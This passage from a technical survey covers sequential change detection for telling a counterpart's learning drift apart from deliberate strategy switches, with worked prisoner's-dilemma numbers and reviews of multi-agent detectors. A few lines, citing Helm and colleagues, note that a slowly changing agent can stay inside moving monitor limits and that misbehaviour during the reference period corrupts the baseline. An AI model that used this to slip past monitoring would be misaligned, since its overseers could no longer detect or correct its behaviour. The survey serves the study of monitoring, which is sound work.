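| 50% | +0.83 | +0.49 |

A counterpart that stays below the break-even rate can still cause many false alarms. If its rate drifts to 15% and stops there, the sum of the CUSUM for 50% still falls on average, but the guaranteed run length of 1,000 rounds no longer holds. The gambler's bet is no longer fair, because each coin now grows by 95% a round on average.

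To find the new guarantee, we need a milder bet that is fair at 15%. Raising both original multipliers to the power 0.3 turns 10 into 2.0 and 0.526 into 0.825, and 0.15 × 2.0 + 0.85 × 0.825 is almost exactly 1. When the original account reaches 1,000 coins, the milder one holds 1,000^0.3, or about 8. The argument that guaranteed an average of at least 1,000 rounds before an alarm now guarantees only about 8. The true average falls from about 4,800 rounds to about 120, so a drift of ten percentage points makes alarms forty times as frequent.

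In the example, the learner's defection rate keeps rising past 15%. The average change in the sum turns positive around round 83. If the sum then rose smoothly from zero, it would reach the threshold of 6.91 around round 118, when the learner defects in 36% of rounds. Chance clusters of defections will usually set off the alarm sooner.

This complicates the earlier advice to design the CUSUM for the smallest change that matters, because that CUSUM also has the lower break-even rate. If a learner settles at 10%, the CUSUM for 15% raises an alarm after roughly 300 rounds. Running separate tests for sudden and slow change, as Jones proposed for nuclear plants, doesn't help, because a learner sets off the test for slow change first.

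An always-cooperating player loses as many points to learned defection as to a deliberate switch, so the alarm is useful even though it indicates the wrong cause. Ending the relationship would be an overreaction, because the player can respond by defecting, and a learner that takes later rounds into account may return to cooperation once defecting no longer benefits it.

### A baseline that moves with the counterpart

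One remedy is to keep updating the baseline, for example by comparing each new move with the defection rate over the last 100 rounds. A counterpart that changes slowly will then stay close to the baseline.

Updating the baseline also hides real switches. Suppose the counterpart's defection rate jumps from 5% to 15%. At first the gap between its rate and the baseline is ten percentage points. Each round replaces an old move in the window with a new one, which closes the gap by a tenth of a point, so after 100 rounds the baseline is 15%. Over those rounds the counterpart will have made only about five more defections than the baseline predicted, and chance alone makes the number of defections in 100 rounds vary by three or four.

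The table compares this window with a 20-round window. The last column shows how far the baseline lags behind the learner from the previous example.

| Length of window | Excess defections before a switch to 15% looks normal | Excess defections before a switch to 50% looks normal | Gap between learner and baseline in round 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 rounds | 1 | 4.5 | 4 points |
| 100 rounds | 5 | 22.5 | 14 points |

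The short window follows the learner closely, but a switch to 15% barely shows up in it. The long window gives the player a fair chance of detecting large switches, but it lags so far behind this learner that the learner may still set off the alarm.

In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) compared fixed and moving baselines on a group of AI agents. They built five agents on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and gave each one a database of questions and answers as its memory. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and 10, such as one about the weather, had answers that changed from time to time. Each agent began with a different share of the answers and could learn the rest only by asking the other agents, five questions at a time.

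In one version, agents kept the answers they already had, while in the other they stored new answers and gave more weight to recent ones. Agents in the first version soon settled into fixed behaviour, and their accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%, no better than chance. Those in the second stayed much more accurate, and their behaviour kept shifting. In this setting, stable behaviour was a sign that an agent had stopped learning, so a monitor that flagged every change would have flagged the better agents.

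To monitor the group, Helm and colleagues reduced all the agents' answers in each round to a single number, chosen so that rounds with similar answers got similar numbers. They then drew control limits two and three standard deviations on either side of an average, as in Shewhart's charts. If the numbers were independent and normally distributed, the wider limits would give a false alarm about once every 370 rounds.

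The fixed limits were calculated from rounds 100 to 300 and left unchanged. After round 300 the number drifted below the average and repeatedly crossed the lower limit, although no agent was misbehaving. The number stayed mostly inside the moving limits, which were recalculated every round from the previous 200. The study also found that an agent that changes its behaviour on purpose can stay within moving limits if it changes slowly enough.

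The comparison of fixed and moving limits comes from one simulated system, and the monitored number describes the whole group rather than any one agent. Helm and colleagues computed that number from the complete record, including later rounds, so a live monitor would need a different calculation. They suggest anchoring the number to a reference period, but note that an agent misbehaving during that period would distort everything measured against the reference.

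They prove some of their conclusions and conjecture others. They prove that once the window has passed a lasting step, moving limits raise alarms exactly as often as before the step, and so can no longer detect it. The proof assumes that the numbers are independent, that they have the same distribution while nothing changes, and that the step moves only their average. They explain that the same thing happens to a CUSUM with a moving baseline, which keeps only the evidence it gathered while the step was entering the window. They also prove their result on slow deliberate change, but this needs further assumptions about how much each act of defection moves the monitored number. They acknowledge that independence does not hold in their simulation, and say that the results extend to numbers that depend weakly on each other.

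Helm and colleagues prove that legitimate changes cause false alarms when a monitor's limits are fixed. According to their theorem, the probability of an alarm is close to 1 in any round after a legitimate shift of more than three standard deviations. That is too high for a shift just over the limit. If the variation is symmetric, only a little more than half of later rounds will fall outside the limit, though an alarm within a few rounds is still almost certain. They only conjecture the broader claim that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate learning and detect every deliberate change.

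*Sequential Monitoring for Distributional Changepoints Using Degenerate U-Statistics* (Boniece, Horváth and Trapani, 2025) develops a test whose baseline falls between these two. The baseline starts as a fixed historical sample and adds later observations once they are old enough, and the test compares it with a window of recent data. Because the baseline keeps its old observations, a lasting change shifts it but never moves it all the way to the new behaviour. If the sample starts with 100 rounds at 5% and then takes in 100 rounds at 15%, the baseline is 10%, so half the original gap to the new rate remains. The baseline also adapts to a learner more slowly as the record grows.

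Their method, like any that starts from a historical sample, assumes that the other agent's behaviour did not change while the player was collecting the sample. Boniece and colleagues provide a separate test of that assumption. It will often be false when the other agent is learning, because learning tends to be fastest at the start of a relationship.

### Changes large enough to matter

Another approach keeps the baseline fixed but ignores small departures from it. The player chooses a tolerance Δ and tests whether the counterpart's average behaviour has moved more than Δ from the baseline. Statisticians call such a departure a relevant change.

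Bastian, Kutta and colleagues (2025) argue in *Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes* that the usual test, which checks whether the average has changed at all, will eventually find a change because some small shift is always present in practice. They demonstrated this with the blood glucose of a volunteer with type 1 diabetes whose insulin pump adjusted its dose automatically. A sensor took a reading about every five minutes for 50 hours, and the first 100 readings, taken overnight, served as the baseline. Four standard monitoring methods raised an alarm 33 to 39 readings later, less than 6% of the way through the monitoring period, while the volunteer's glucose was well within the normal range. The paper's new test, which tolerated changes of up to 4 millimoles per litre, raised no alarm.

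The test first looks for change points by comparing neighbouring stretches of the record, so that data from before a change do not distort the estimate of what came after. It then averages the observations since the latest change point. Finally, it compares this average with the baseline and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds Δ by more than noise would explain. The alarm threshold limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, which is the stronger of the two guarantees discussed for the CUSUM. This guarantee is approximate and relies on a long enough baseline period.

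In simulations with a tolerance of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the test never raised an alarm when the average stayed inside the tolerance. When the average moved exactly to the edge of the tolerance, the false-alarm rate was usually 5% or less, but it reached 10% in some cases with a baseline of 50 observations. When the largest departure exceeded the tolerance by 0.1 to 1, the test detected it in 72% of runs with 50 baseline observations and in 88% with 200. These figures are for independent noise and the most sensitive setting.

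A second example used German opinion polls from 2020 to 2022. The four standard methods raised alarms within the first 35 polls after the baseline period and stopped, so they missed the larger movements that followed. The new method continued, and at each date it reported the largest tolerance that the data would reject. For the Christian Democrats this figure rose from under 1 percentage point to almost 4 in the spring of 2021 and to 6 by early 2022. The baseline still mattered for the Greens, whose support was unsteady during that period, and the method found two changes soon after monitoring began.

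*Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series* (Bastian and Dette, 2025) develops a related test for a record that is already complete and whose average may change smoothly. The test compares the baseline with averages over both short and long stretches. Bastian and Dette show that short stretches are better for dating a jump and long ones for dating a gradual change.

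The weakness of both tests is that someone has to justify Δ. Climate records have a natural choice, the 1.5 °C of the Paris Agreement, but Bastian and Dette say that other applications need careful discussion case by case. When there is no natural choice, they suggest reporting the smallest Δ that the data do not reject. For July minimum temperatures at Australian weather stations, compared with the period up to 1950, this was 1.74 °C at Gayndah and 0.17 °C at Hobart. A player who learns this way that the counterpart's defection rate has moved by at least eight points still has to decide whether eight points is too much.

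In a repeated game, the payoffs can help with that decision. A player who always cooperates earns 2.85 points a round when the counterpart defects in 5% of rounds and 2.55 when it defects in 15%, so tolerating the rise loses 0.3 points a round. Punishing the counterpart with 20 rounds of mutual defection would earn the player 1 point a round instead of 2.55, a loss of 31 points. Even if this restored the old rate, the player would gain overall only if more than about 100 rounds remained afterwards. A tolerance of ten percentage points is therefore reasonable in a short relationship, but in a long one it can lose more points than punishment would.

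A player can also build a tolerance into the CUSUM by raising its baseline. Unnikrishnan and colleagues studied the case where the player knows only that normal behaviour lies within some range. If the range meets a technical condition, the best test in the worst case is an ordinary CUSUM whose baseline is the behaviour in that range most similar to the behaviour after the change. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* calls this baseline the least favourable distribution. For a player who accepts any defection rate up to 15%, the baseline is 15%.

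This suits a learner well, because *Non-Parametric Quickest Mean Change Detection* (2021) reports that the test remains optimal even if the distribution varies over time within its range. The learner can therefore drift in any way below the ceiling without weakening the guarantee. The table shows what the player gives up in exchange. In every row, the average run length is guaranteed to be at least 1,000 rounds for any counterpart that stays at or below the ceiling.

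| Highest defection rate accepted as normal | Break-even rate | Delay, switch to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21.8% | 8.3 rounds |
| 10% | 26.8% | 13.5 rounds |
| 15% | 30.6% | 20.5 rounds |
| 20% | 33.9% | 31 rounds |

Accepting rates up to 15% makes the delay about two and a half times as long. It also lets a counterpart that switches to 25% go undetected for a long time, because 25% is below the new break-even rate. A test of this kind needs only the simple running sum, and in simulations by Unnikrishnan and colleagues it sometimes did better than the generalised likelihood ratio test at moderate false-alarm rates.

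Sometimes the player knows that a particular change is harmless. *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change* (Lau and Tay, 2019) gives the example of a motor bearing. Its vibrations change when the motor goes from idling to working, and change in another way when the bearing fails, but only the failure should raise an alarm. Lau and Tay's test compares how well a failure explains the recent data with the best explanation that involves no failure, allowing the harmless change to have happened at any time. A simpler method would detect the harmless change first and then reset the baseline, but any mistake in the first stage would carry over to the second.

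Their method also needs more data, because its window of recent rounds must be long enough for evidence to reach the threshold at the slowest rate that any combination of normal and faulty behaviour allows. In the running example, suppose the harmless change is a move to 15% defections, perhaps because the stakes have risen. The slowest rate is then 0.337 a round instead of 0.83, so the window must cover more than 20 rounds instead of about 8. The method also works only for harmless changes that the player can describe in advance, and few learners are that predictable.

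### Drift as part of the model

The player can also model drift as part of normal behaviour and look for jumps on top of it. Romano, Rigaill and colleagues (2020) do this in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* with a method called DeCAFS. They model a record as the sum of a level that wanders by a small random amount at each step, occasional jumps in that level, and noise in which each error tends to resemble the one before.

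The algorithm searches for the history of the level that explains the record with the lowest total penalty. Each step in the level adds either an amount proportional to the square of the step or a fixed jump penalty, whichever is smaller. Small steps therefore count as drift and large ones as jumps. The theory behind the algorithm supports a jump penalty a little over 2 ln n for a record of n observations. With 200 observations, steps larger than about 3.3 times a typical drift step count as jumps.

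Romano and colleagues tried DeCAFS on about 4,000 measurements from a probe lowered into a borehole, where the readings jump when the probe enters a new layer of rock. A standard method that assumes a constant level between jumps found far too many jumps, and fewer but still too many with a higher penalty. DeCAFS gave a much more plausible division into layers. In simulations with drift, it was more accurate than the methods that ignored the drift.

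Its accuracy still fell quickly as the drift grew, as did that of every other method they compared. Part of the reason is that when the level drifts, old observations give little information about where it was just before a jump. Romano and colleagues show that the information about the jump then stays below a fixed amount, however long the record is. If the level were constant between jumps, a longer record on either side of a suspected jump would give a better estimate of its size.

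Suppose a counterpart's defection rate starts at 5% and moves about half a percentage point in a random direction each round, which typically adds up to about five points over 100 rounds. However long the record, the player can then estimate the rate just before a suspected switch no more precisely than from 44 rounds of steady behaviour. A switch from 5% to 15% would stand out from the drift and the noise by only about two standard deviations, and waiting longer would not improve this, as it would with a constant baseline.

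The player also has to estimate how large the normal drift is. Romano and colleagues warn that data from a level that wanders a lot look much like data from a constant level with strongly correlated errors. In one set of simulations, the level rose and fell slowly without ever jumping, but in about half the runs this movement was wrongly estimated as correlated errors, which led to more false detections. DeCAFS also analyses a complete record rather than raising an alarm as moves arrive, and it assumes measurements on a continuous scale, so the player would have to group moves into blocks and use the share of defections in each.

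### How fast a learner can change

A player who knows something about how the counterpart learns can instead use how fast it learns. Under multiplicative weights, each round multiplies the odds of defecting by e^(η × gap), where the gap is the payoff from defecting minus the payoff from cooperating. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the gap is at most 1, so the logarithm of the odds rises by at most η a round. A defection rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, which have a logarithm of −2.944, and a rate of 50% means even odds, which have a logarithm of 0. With η = 0.05, going from 5% to 50% therefore takes at least 59 rounds (2.944/0.05 = 58.9). In the prisoner's dilemma, where the gap is never more than 0.4, it takes at least 148.

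A CUSUM detects a switch to 50% defection in only about 8 rounds. In that time, even the fastest learner with this step size could only have gone from 5% to 7.3%, so a counterpart that defects half the time after 8 rounds has almost certainly not learned to do so by this rule.

The player can build the limit on how fast the learner can change into the test. For each possible change point, the baseline starts at 5% and rises as fast as learning allows, to 5.2% after one round and 8% after ten. Each move then counts as evidence of a switch only to the extent that a switch explains it better than the fastest possible learning does. For a switch to 50%, this raises the first-order detection delay from 8.3 rounds to just under 10.

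This works because a switch to 50% produces enough evidence to reach the threshold long before a learner could reach that rate. It fails for a switch to 15%, because the fastest learner gets from 5% to 15% in 25 rounds, while the CUSUM needs about 98 to detect the switch. Before the learner could have caught up, the moves supply about 0.6 units of evidence on average, against a threshold of 6.91. Speed therefore distinguishes switching from learning when the change is large and the learner is slow, but not when the change is small.

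The test also needs the right starting rate. If the counterpart has been learning for 100 rounds and now defects in 20% of rounds, a baseline that starts at 5% will produce false alarms. The player must then estimate the current rate from recent moves, which brings back the difficulties of the moving baseline.

The bound depends heavily on the step size. With η = 0.5 instead of 0.05, the learner can go from 5% to 50% in 6 rounds, sooner than a CUSUM would usually detect a switch. The learner in the three records at the start, whose defection rate rose by five points a round, would have needed a step size of at least 0.75 for its first step, which is large enough to make learning look almost the same as switching.

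How fast a learner can drift also depends on what it counts as a payoff. If it scores an action by the expected total payoff over all later rounds, with each round worth 5% less than the one before, the gap between two actions' scores can be as large as 20 instead of 1. With the same step size, the learner can then move from 5% to 50% in 3 rounds.

Other learning rules also limit how fast an agent's behaviour can change. *Slowly Changing Adversarial Bandit Algorithms are Efficient for Discounted MDPs* (Kash, Reyzin and Yu, 2022) defines an algorithm as slowly changing if the absolute changes in its action probabilities add up to no more than a fixed cap in any round. With a cap of 0.01, going from 5% to 50% defections takes at least 90 rounds, because the probabilities of cooperating and defecting each change by 0.45. The paper's performance guarantees are strongest when the cap is around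 one over the square root of the number of rounds, which is about 0.01 for a game of 10,000 rounds. A counterpart designed to learn well over a long game may therefore have a reason to change slowly.

One of the algorithms that Kash and colleagues prove to be slowly changing is EXP3, a version of exponential weights for a learner that sees only the payoff of the action it took. To make up for the missing information, EXP3 divides that payoff by the probability of having chosen the action, so a rare action has a large effect on the weights. Suppose a learner with η = 0.05 defects in 5% of rounds, and one defection earns the full payoff of 1. The learner treats this as a payoff of 20, and its defection rate jumps to 12.5% in a single round. Twelve defections in a row, each earning the full payoff, would take the rate past 50%. A learner that saw the payoffs of both actions would need 59 rounds.

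EXP3 therefore changes fastest relative to multiplicative weights when a mostly loyal counterpart has just discovered that defection gives a higher payoff, which is the case that concerns the player most. To set a speed limit for learning drift, the player would need to know both the counterpart's step size and which feedback it receives. If the player knows neither, it can use the fastest drift in the past record as the limit, provided it is sure that none of that drift was a switch.

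## What the detector observes

The tests described so far score the counterpart's moves with probabilities that the player knows or can estimate. An agent that learns a game by playing it often starts without these probabilities. It may have only a rough model of the counterpart, or a record of its own payoffs. Between 2014 and 2024, researchers in multi-agent learning built several programs for such agents and tested them mostly on counterparts that switched abruptly from one fixed strategy to another. The programs differ mainly in the signal they test, and each signal can miss some kinds of change.

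| Signal | A change it can miss |
|---|---|
| The counterpart's moves | A change in how it would answer moves that the agent never makes |
| Errors of a model that predicts those moves | A change that makes the counterpart easier to predict, such as from defecting in 60% of rounds to always defecting |
| Distance between a model of earlier play and a model of recent play | A change that lasts for only part of the recent stretch |
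| The agent's own payoffs | A change that leaves the total the same, such as defections that move from the start of a game to its end |

### Comparing two models

The earliest of these programs, MDP-CL, dates from 2014. Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2016), in *An exploration strategy for non-stationary opponents*, describe how it works. The agent treats the counterpart as a Markov decision process, which is a table that gives, for each situation and each action, the probability of every next situation and the payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma the situation can be the last pair of moves, so the table has four situations and two actions, or eight entries. The program then follows four steps:

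1. Play at random for w rounds and fill in the table from the results.
2. Calculate the policy that earns most against that table, and play it.
3. After every further w rounds, build a second table from the new play and measure its distance from the first.
4. If the distance is greater than κ, discard both tables and return to step 1. Otherwise carry on.

The threshold is κ, but the window length w also affects both errors. In the running example, a defection rate estimated from 30 rounds has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so two estimates from an unchanged counterpart typically differ by 5 or 6 points. A switch to 50% would stand out from that noise, but a switch to 15% often would not. A longer window reduces the noise, but the agent can't raise an alarm until a window ends, and a window that includes the switch mixes the two policies. The agent keeps using the first table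 until an alarm, so drift from learning will eventually trigger one, as it would with any fixed baseline.

### Counting wrong predictions

The same group next built a program called DriftER, which checks for a change every round. The agent uses its table to predict what will happen next and records whether the prediction was right. From this record it estimates the probability of an error and calculates the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. *Detecting Switches Against Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which the agent declares a switch when this upper limit has risen n times in a row, where n is the threshold. The agent then discards the table and learns a new one.

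The upper limit falls after every correct prediction and rises after a wrong one, except in the unusual case where every prediction so far has been wrong. A run of n rises is therefore a run of n wrong predictions, so the rule works much like Au and Nau's count of broken rules.

Suppose an unchanged counterpart makes a mistake with probability ε in each round, and these mistakes are the only cause of wrong predictions. The chance that the next n predictions are all wrong is then ε^n. DriftER's theorem sets this chance equal to a small number δ, which gives n = ln δ / ln ε. If ε is 5% and δ is 1%, n is about 1.5, which rounds up to 2.

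The theorem limits the chance of a false alarm in one particular stretch of n rounds, but the agent checks after every round. The average wait for a first run of n errors is (ε^−n − 1)/(1 − ε) rounds. Replacing ε in this formula with the defection rate after the switch gives the average detection delay.

| Wrong predictions in a row needed | Average rounds before a false alarm | Delay, switch to 50% | Delay, switch to 15% |
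|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 420 | 6 rounds | 51 rounds |
| 3 | 8,400 | 14 rounds | 350 rounds |
| 4 | 168,000 | 30 rounds | 2,300 rounds |

Requiring one more error makes false alarms twenty times rarer, but it roughly doubles the delay for the blatant switch and multiplies it by nearly seven for the subtle one. A CUSUM designed for the right switch, with a guaranteed run length of 8,400 rounds, would take about 11 rounds to detect the switch to 50% and about 130 to detect the switch to 15%. The theorem also gives no information about how soon an alarm follows a real switch.

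A learning counterpart breaks the assumption that mistakes never happen more often than ε. The learner from the previous section starts by defecting in 5% of rounds. By the time it defects in 15% of rounds, a run of three wrong predictions is 27 times as likely. An alarm becomes more likely than not by about round 115, when the learner defects in 35% of rounds. After the alarm, the agent starts to learn a new table, assuming that the counterpart's behaviour will stay the same while it does so. If the agent plays at random for 25 rounds to learn the table, the learner's defection rate rises to about 44%, so the new table is already out of date when it is complete.

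Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues first tried DriftER in *Learning Against Non-Stationary Opponents in Double Auctions* (2015), using Power TAC, a simulated electricity market in which brokers bid for energy. They used a more tolerant rule, which raised an alarm when the error had risen in at least m of the last n rounds. A rival broker bid at most 20 until hour 100 and at most 34 after that. The learning agent could bid 15, 20, 25, 30 or 35, so three of its bids beat the rival before the switch and only one did afterwards.

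Over ten runs, DriftER took 33 hours on average to detect the switch, while MDP-CL, with a 25-hour window, took 85. DriftER also bought about 50% more energy than MDP-CL, but its average profit in the full market was 3% lower, a gap much smaller than the variation between runs.

### Payoffs as evidence

At each alarm, MDP-CL and DriftER discard everything they have learned, even if the counterpart has returned to an earlier strategy. BPR+, which Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents*, keeps a library of known strategies and the best response to each. It also stores the expected distribution of payoffs for each pairing of strategy and response. After each round, the agent uses Bayes' rule and the payoff it received to update the probability that the counterpart is playing each strategy. It then picks its response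 according to these probabilities.

Two settings act as thresholds. The first is a small floor on the probability the agent gives each known strategy. It does the same job as the hazard rate in Bayesian detection, so with a lower floor the agent needs more evidence to detect a change. The second is for detecting strategies outside the library. If the recent payoffs have an average probability below ρ under every known strategy for n rounds, the agent starts to learn a new one. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues used ρ = 0.8 and n = 7.

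The tests of BPR+ used a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 4 points rather than 5. When the counterpart switched from tit for tat to constant defection halfway through a 100-round game, BPR+ detected the change within 3 rounds. A version of MDP-CL that was also given the possible strategies needed more than 30 rounds to reach the best payoff. When the counterpart switched at round 100 to a strategy that was not in BPR+'s library, BPR+ took until about round 160 to learn it. When the same strategy came back at round 300, BPR+ found the right response in about 3 rounds. Recognising an old strategy is therefore far quicker than learning a new one, but it works only if the library contains the right strategy.

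In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoff from each round is as informative as the counterpart's move, because it reveals that move. A payoff summed over many moves reveals less. A cooperator who is told only that it scored 24 points in ten rounds knows that the counterpart defected twice, but not when or in response to what. Observing individual moves can also let an agent identify its opponent's behaviour sooner. In a grid game in Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers's *Learning against sequential opponents in repeated stochastic games*, the agent updated its beliefs after every move its opponent made, and by the end of one game it had a good idea whether the opponent was friendly or hostile. This was easier because opponents changed every ten games and the agent's model assumed changes at about that interval.

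Other programs use a still coarser signal, the win rate. In *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents*, Yang, Hao and colleagues (2018) describe an agent that concludes it faces an unknown strategy when its win rate over the last h games falls below a threshold. They note that a larger h makes detection more accurate but slower. For example, an agent that normally wins 80% of its games has a 0.6% chance of winning fewer than half of ten games through bad luck, and a 0.06% chance of doing so over twenty games.

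### A running error for each policy

Everett presented the Switching Agent Model in *Learning Against Non-Stationary Agents with Opponent Modeling & Deep Reinforcement Learning* to try to handle both gradual learning and sudden shifts in another agent's behaviour. The agent models its counterpart's policy and keeps a running total of the model's errors. If the total passes a threshold, the agent infers that the counterpart has switched. The total decays over time so that chance errors do not build up. In *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024) objected that the Switching Agent Model suited only counterparts with deterministic actions, and that its description did not specify how fast the total should decay or which response to choose after a switch.

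Their own program, OPS-DeMo, starts with a bank of policies that the counterpart might follow and a trained response to each. It keeps a running error for every policy in the bank. After each move, the program does the following:

1. Add 1 minus the probability that the policy gave to the observed move.
2. Subtract an allowance, which is a weighted average of the error to expect if the counterpart follows the policy and the error to expect if it moves at random. The weight on the first is α, the strictness factor.
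3. If the result is below zero, set it to zero. If it is above the threshold, set it to the threshold.

When the running error of the policy the agent has assumed reaches the threshold, the agent switches to the policy with the lowest running error and halves that error.

Apart from the cap, this is the CUSUM recursion with a different score. In the running example, the assumed policy defects in 5% of rounds, so a cooperation has an error of 0.05 and a defection 0.95. The average error is 0.095 if the counterpart follows the policy and 0.5 if it moves at random. With α at 0.8, the allowance is 0.8 × 0.095 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.176. A cooperation then lowers the running error by 0.126 and a defection raises it by 0.774.

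With only two possible moves, any score of this kind is proportional to a log-likelihood ratio for some switch, and the strictness factor determines which one.

| Strictness factor α | Break-even rate | Switch for which the test is the ideal CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 21.8% | 5% to 50% |
| 0.80 | 14.0% | 5% to 28% |
| 0.95 | 7.3% | 5% to 10% |
| 0.99 | 5.4% | 5% to 5.9% |

At 0.63, OPS-DeMo is the running example's CUSUM on a different scale, so the threshold of 6.91 becomes 2.1. At 0.99, the break-even rate is barely above the normal accident rate. The agent would need to raise the threshold to about 35 to guarantee 1,000 rounds between false alarms, and would then take about 86 rounds to detect a switch to 50%.

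Mridul and colleagues tried strictness factors from 0.8 to 0.99 and found that the agent identified its counterpart's policy more accurately at higher values, though they warn that noise may cause false alarms at those values. Their test was a grid game in which two predators had to catch two prey. One predator changed its target every 100 steps, and its partner had to work out the current target from the first predator's moves. With OPS-DeMo, the partner averaged 90 points per episode, compared with 60 for an agent that had trained with a switching partner but had no detector. Its rewards also varied less, with a standard deviation of 19 rather than 53. The test was easier than facing an agent with an unknown policy, because the bank held only two policies and the agent knew both in advance.

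When there are more than two possible moves, the score differs more from the log-likelihood ratio. A move that the policy makes once in ten rounds adds 0.9 and a move that it makes once in a thousand adds 0.999, although the second is a hundred times less probable. The method also cannot detect any change if the assumed policy chooses among all moves with equal probability, because every move then produces the same error, the allowance equals that error, and the total stays at zero. An agent using OPS-DeMo could not detect a rock-paper-scissors player's switch from choosing at random to always playing rock. Mridul and colleagues leave such uniformly random policies to future work.

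### Changes that the agent's own play hides

All four signals depend on what the agent itself does. Suppose the counterpart always defects, and the agent has learned to defect in return. If the counterpart then switches to tit for tat, it keeps defecting because it copies the agent's moves. The counterpart's moves, the agent's model, the model's errors and the agent's payoffs all stay the same, an effect known as shadowing. Both players go on earning 1 point a round when they could earn 3. The CUSUM section described the opposite case, in which a player who always cooperates cannot recognise tit for tat.

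Hernandez-Leal and colleagues found the same problem in a bargaining game. A seller at first accepts nothing below 8, so the buyer's best policy is to offer 8 immediately. Later the seller becomes willing to accept 6 from the third turn onwards. A buyer who still opens with 8 has the offer accepted every time, and so never observes the change.

The remedy is drift exploration, continuing to try other actions after learning a best response. The simplest version plays a random action in a fixed share of rounds. The version in BPR+ explores more when recent payoffs are low. The table gives its average payoffs over 100 games of 100 rounds. The counterpart changed its behaviour halfway through each game.

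| Counterpart's switch | Perfect knowledge | BPR+ with exploration | BPR+ without exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant defection to tit for tat | 2.0 | 1.67 | 0.99 |
| Constant defection to Pavlov | 2.0 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Tit for tat to constant defection | 2.0 | 1.90 | 1.95 |
| Pavlov to tit for tat | 3.0 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

Only the first switch needs exploration. Pavlov is detectable without it because it answers mutual defection with cooperation, and a cooperator immediately notices a switch from tit for tat to constant defection. In the second and third rows, exploration lowers the agent's score by 0.05 points a round without any benefit. The switch in the last row is also hidden, since both strategies cooperate with a cooperator, but the best response hardly changes.

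How often an agent should test its counterpart depends on how often counterparts switch strategy. Suppose the agent is locked in mutual defection and tests the counterpart by cooperating once every τ rounds. Each test loses 1 point, so testing loses 1/τ points a round. If the counterpart has switched to tit for tat, it will cooperate on its next move, revealing the switch. Until the next test, which is τ/2 rounds away on average, the agent earns 1 point a round instead of 3, so each switch loses it about τ points. If such switches happen v times a round, the total loss is 1/τ + v·τ points a round, which is lowest when τ is one over the square root of v. With one switch in 500 rounds, the agent should test about every 22 rounds, and it loses 0.09 points a round. With one in 10,000, it should test every 100 rounds. If the counterpart also makes mistakes, one test is not enough and the loss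 is higher.

Exploration also has a drawback that this sum leaves out. The counterpart may be judging the agent's moves in the same way, and it can't tell an experiment from a betrayal. An agent that cooperates except for a few exploratory defections in every hundred rounds looks like an ordinary partner that makes mistakes. If it defects in more than 21.8% of rounds, it will soon set off the CUSUM from the running example. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues warn that some exploratory actions can provoke the counterpart to change its strategy.

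### Testing what has gone stale

Random exploration wastes rounds on actions whose results the agent already knows. R-max#, which the same 2016 paper introduced, explores only what has gone out of date. It builds on R-max, an older algorithm that assumes every untried action earns the highest possible payoff, which gives the agent a reason to try each one. Once R-max has tried an action m times in a given situation, it treats the table entry for that action and situation as known. When a known entry has not been updated for more than τ rounds, R-max# erases it, assumes the highest payoff again and recalculates the policy.

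R-max# therefore raises no alarm. Its equivalent of a threshold is τ, which sets the time between tests. A smaller τ shortens the delay in recognising a change but wastes more rounds on testing. In the bargaining game, where the seller's policy changed at round 100, the average payoff depended heavily on τ.

| Rounds before an entry expires (τ) | Buyer's average payoff |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.10 |
| 60 | 1.64 |
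| 100 | 2.16 |
| 140 | 1.75 |
| 180 | 1.74 |
| Entries never expire | 1.79 |

The best result came when the expiry date matched the date of the switch, which a real buyer would not know. With the wrong expiry date, the buyer did worse than if it had never explored again.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues prove that R-max# will, with high probability, learn the counterpart's new strategy and earn close to the best possible payoff against it. The proof assumes that the counterpart keeps each strategy for at least 2τ rounds and that the agent can try every action in every situation within a limited time. It also requires τ to be above a minimum. For example, an agent in the prisoner's dilemma might plan ten rounds ahead and aim to come within 0.2 of the best average payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence. Even if it needs to try each action only twice, as in the experiments, the formula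 gives a minimum τ of about 16,000 rounds, leaving out constant factors. The experiments used values below 200, which the guarantee does not cover.

The guarantee did not lead to better results in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers ran 100 games of 1,000 rounds. In each round, the counterpart had a fixed chance of drawing a new strategy at random from tit for tat, Pavlov and constant defection. The researchers gave each program its best settings.

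| Program | Average payoff, 1% chance of a new draw | Average payoff, 2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 2.33 | 2.32 |
| R-max# combined with MDP-CL's comparison of models | 2.09 | 2.05 |
| MDP-CL with random exploration | 2.05 | 1.94 |
| MDP-CL without exploration | 1.84 | 1.70 |
| R-max# alone | 1.73 | 1.69 |

R-max# alone did worse than MDP-CL without any exploration. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues explain that R-max# explores continually and does not properly use what it has learned. It stops updating an entry once the entry counts as known, so every entry expires on schedule, including those the agent uses all the time. The combination of the two did best because the agent both tested its counterpart and had an explicit rule for deciding that the counterpart had changed.

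### Payoffs during joint training

Detecting a change is harder when all the agents are still learning, because their payoffs vary even when nothing else changes. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva studied this problem in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026). They trained two agents, a speaker and a listener, together for 40,000 short episodes. The speaker saw the colour of a goal and sent a message. The listener saw the landmarks and had to move to the right one. Both received the same payoff. At episode 20,000, the researchers changed the rule so that the rewarded landmark was the one farthest from the original goal.

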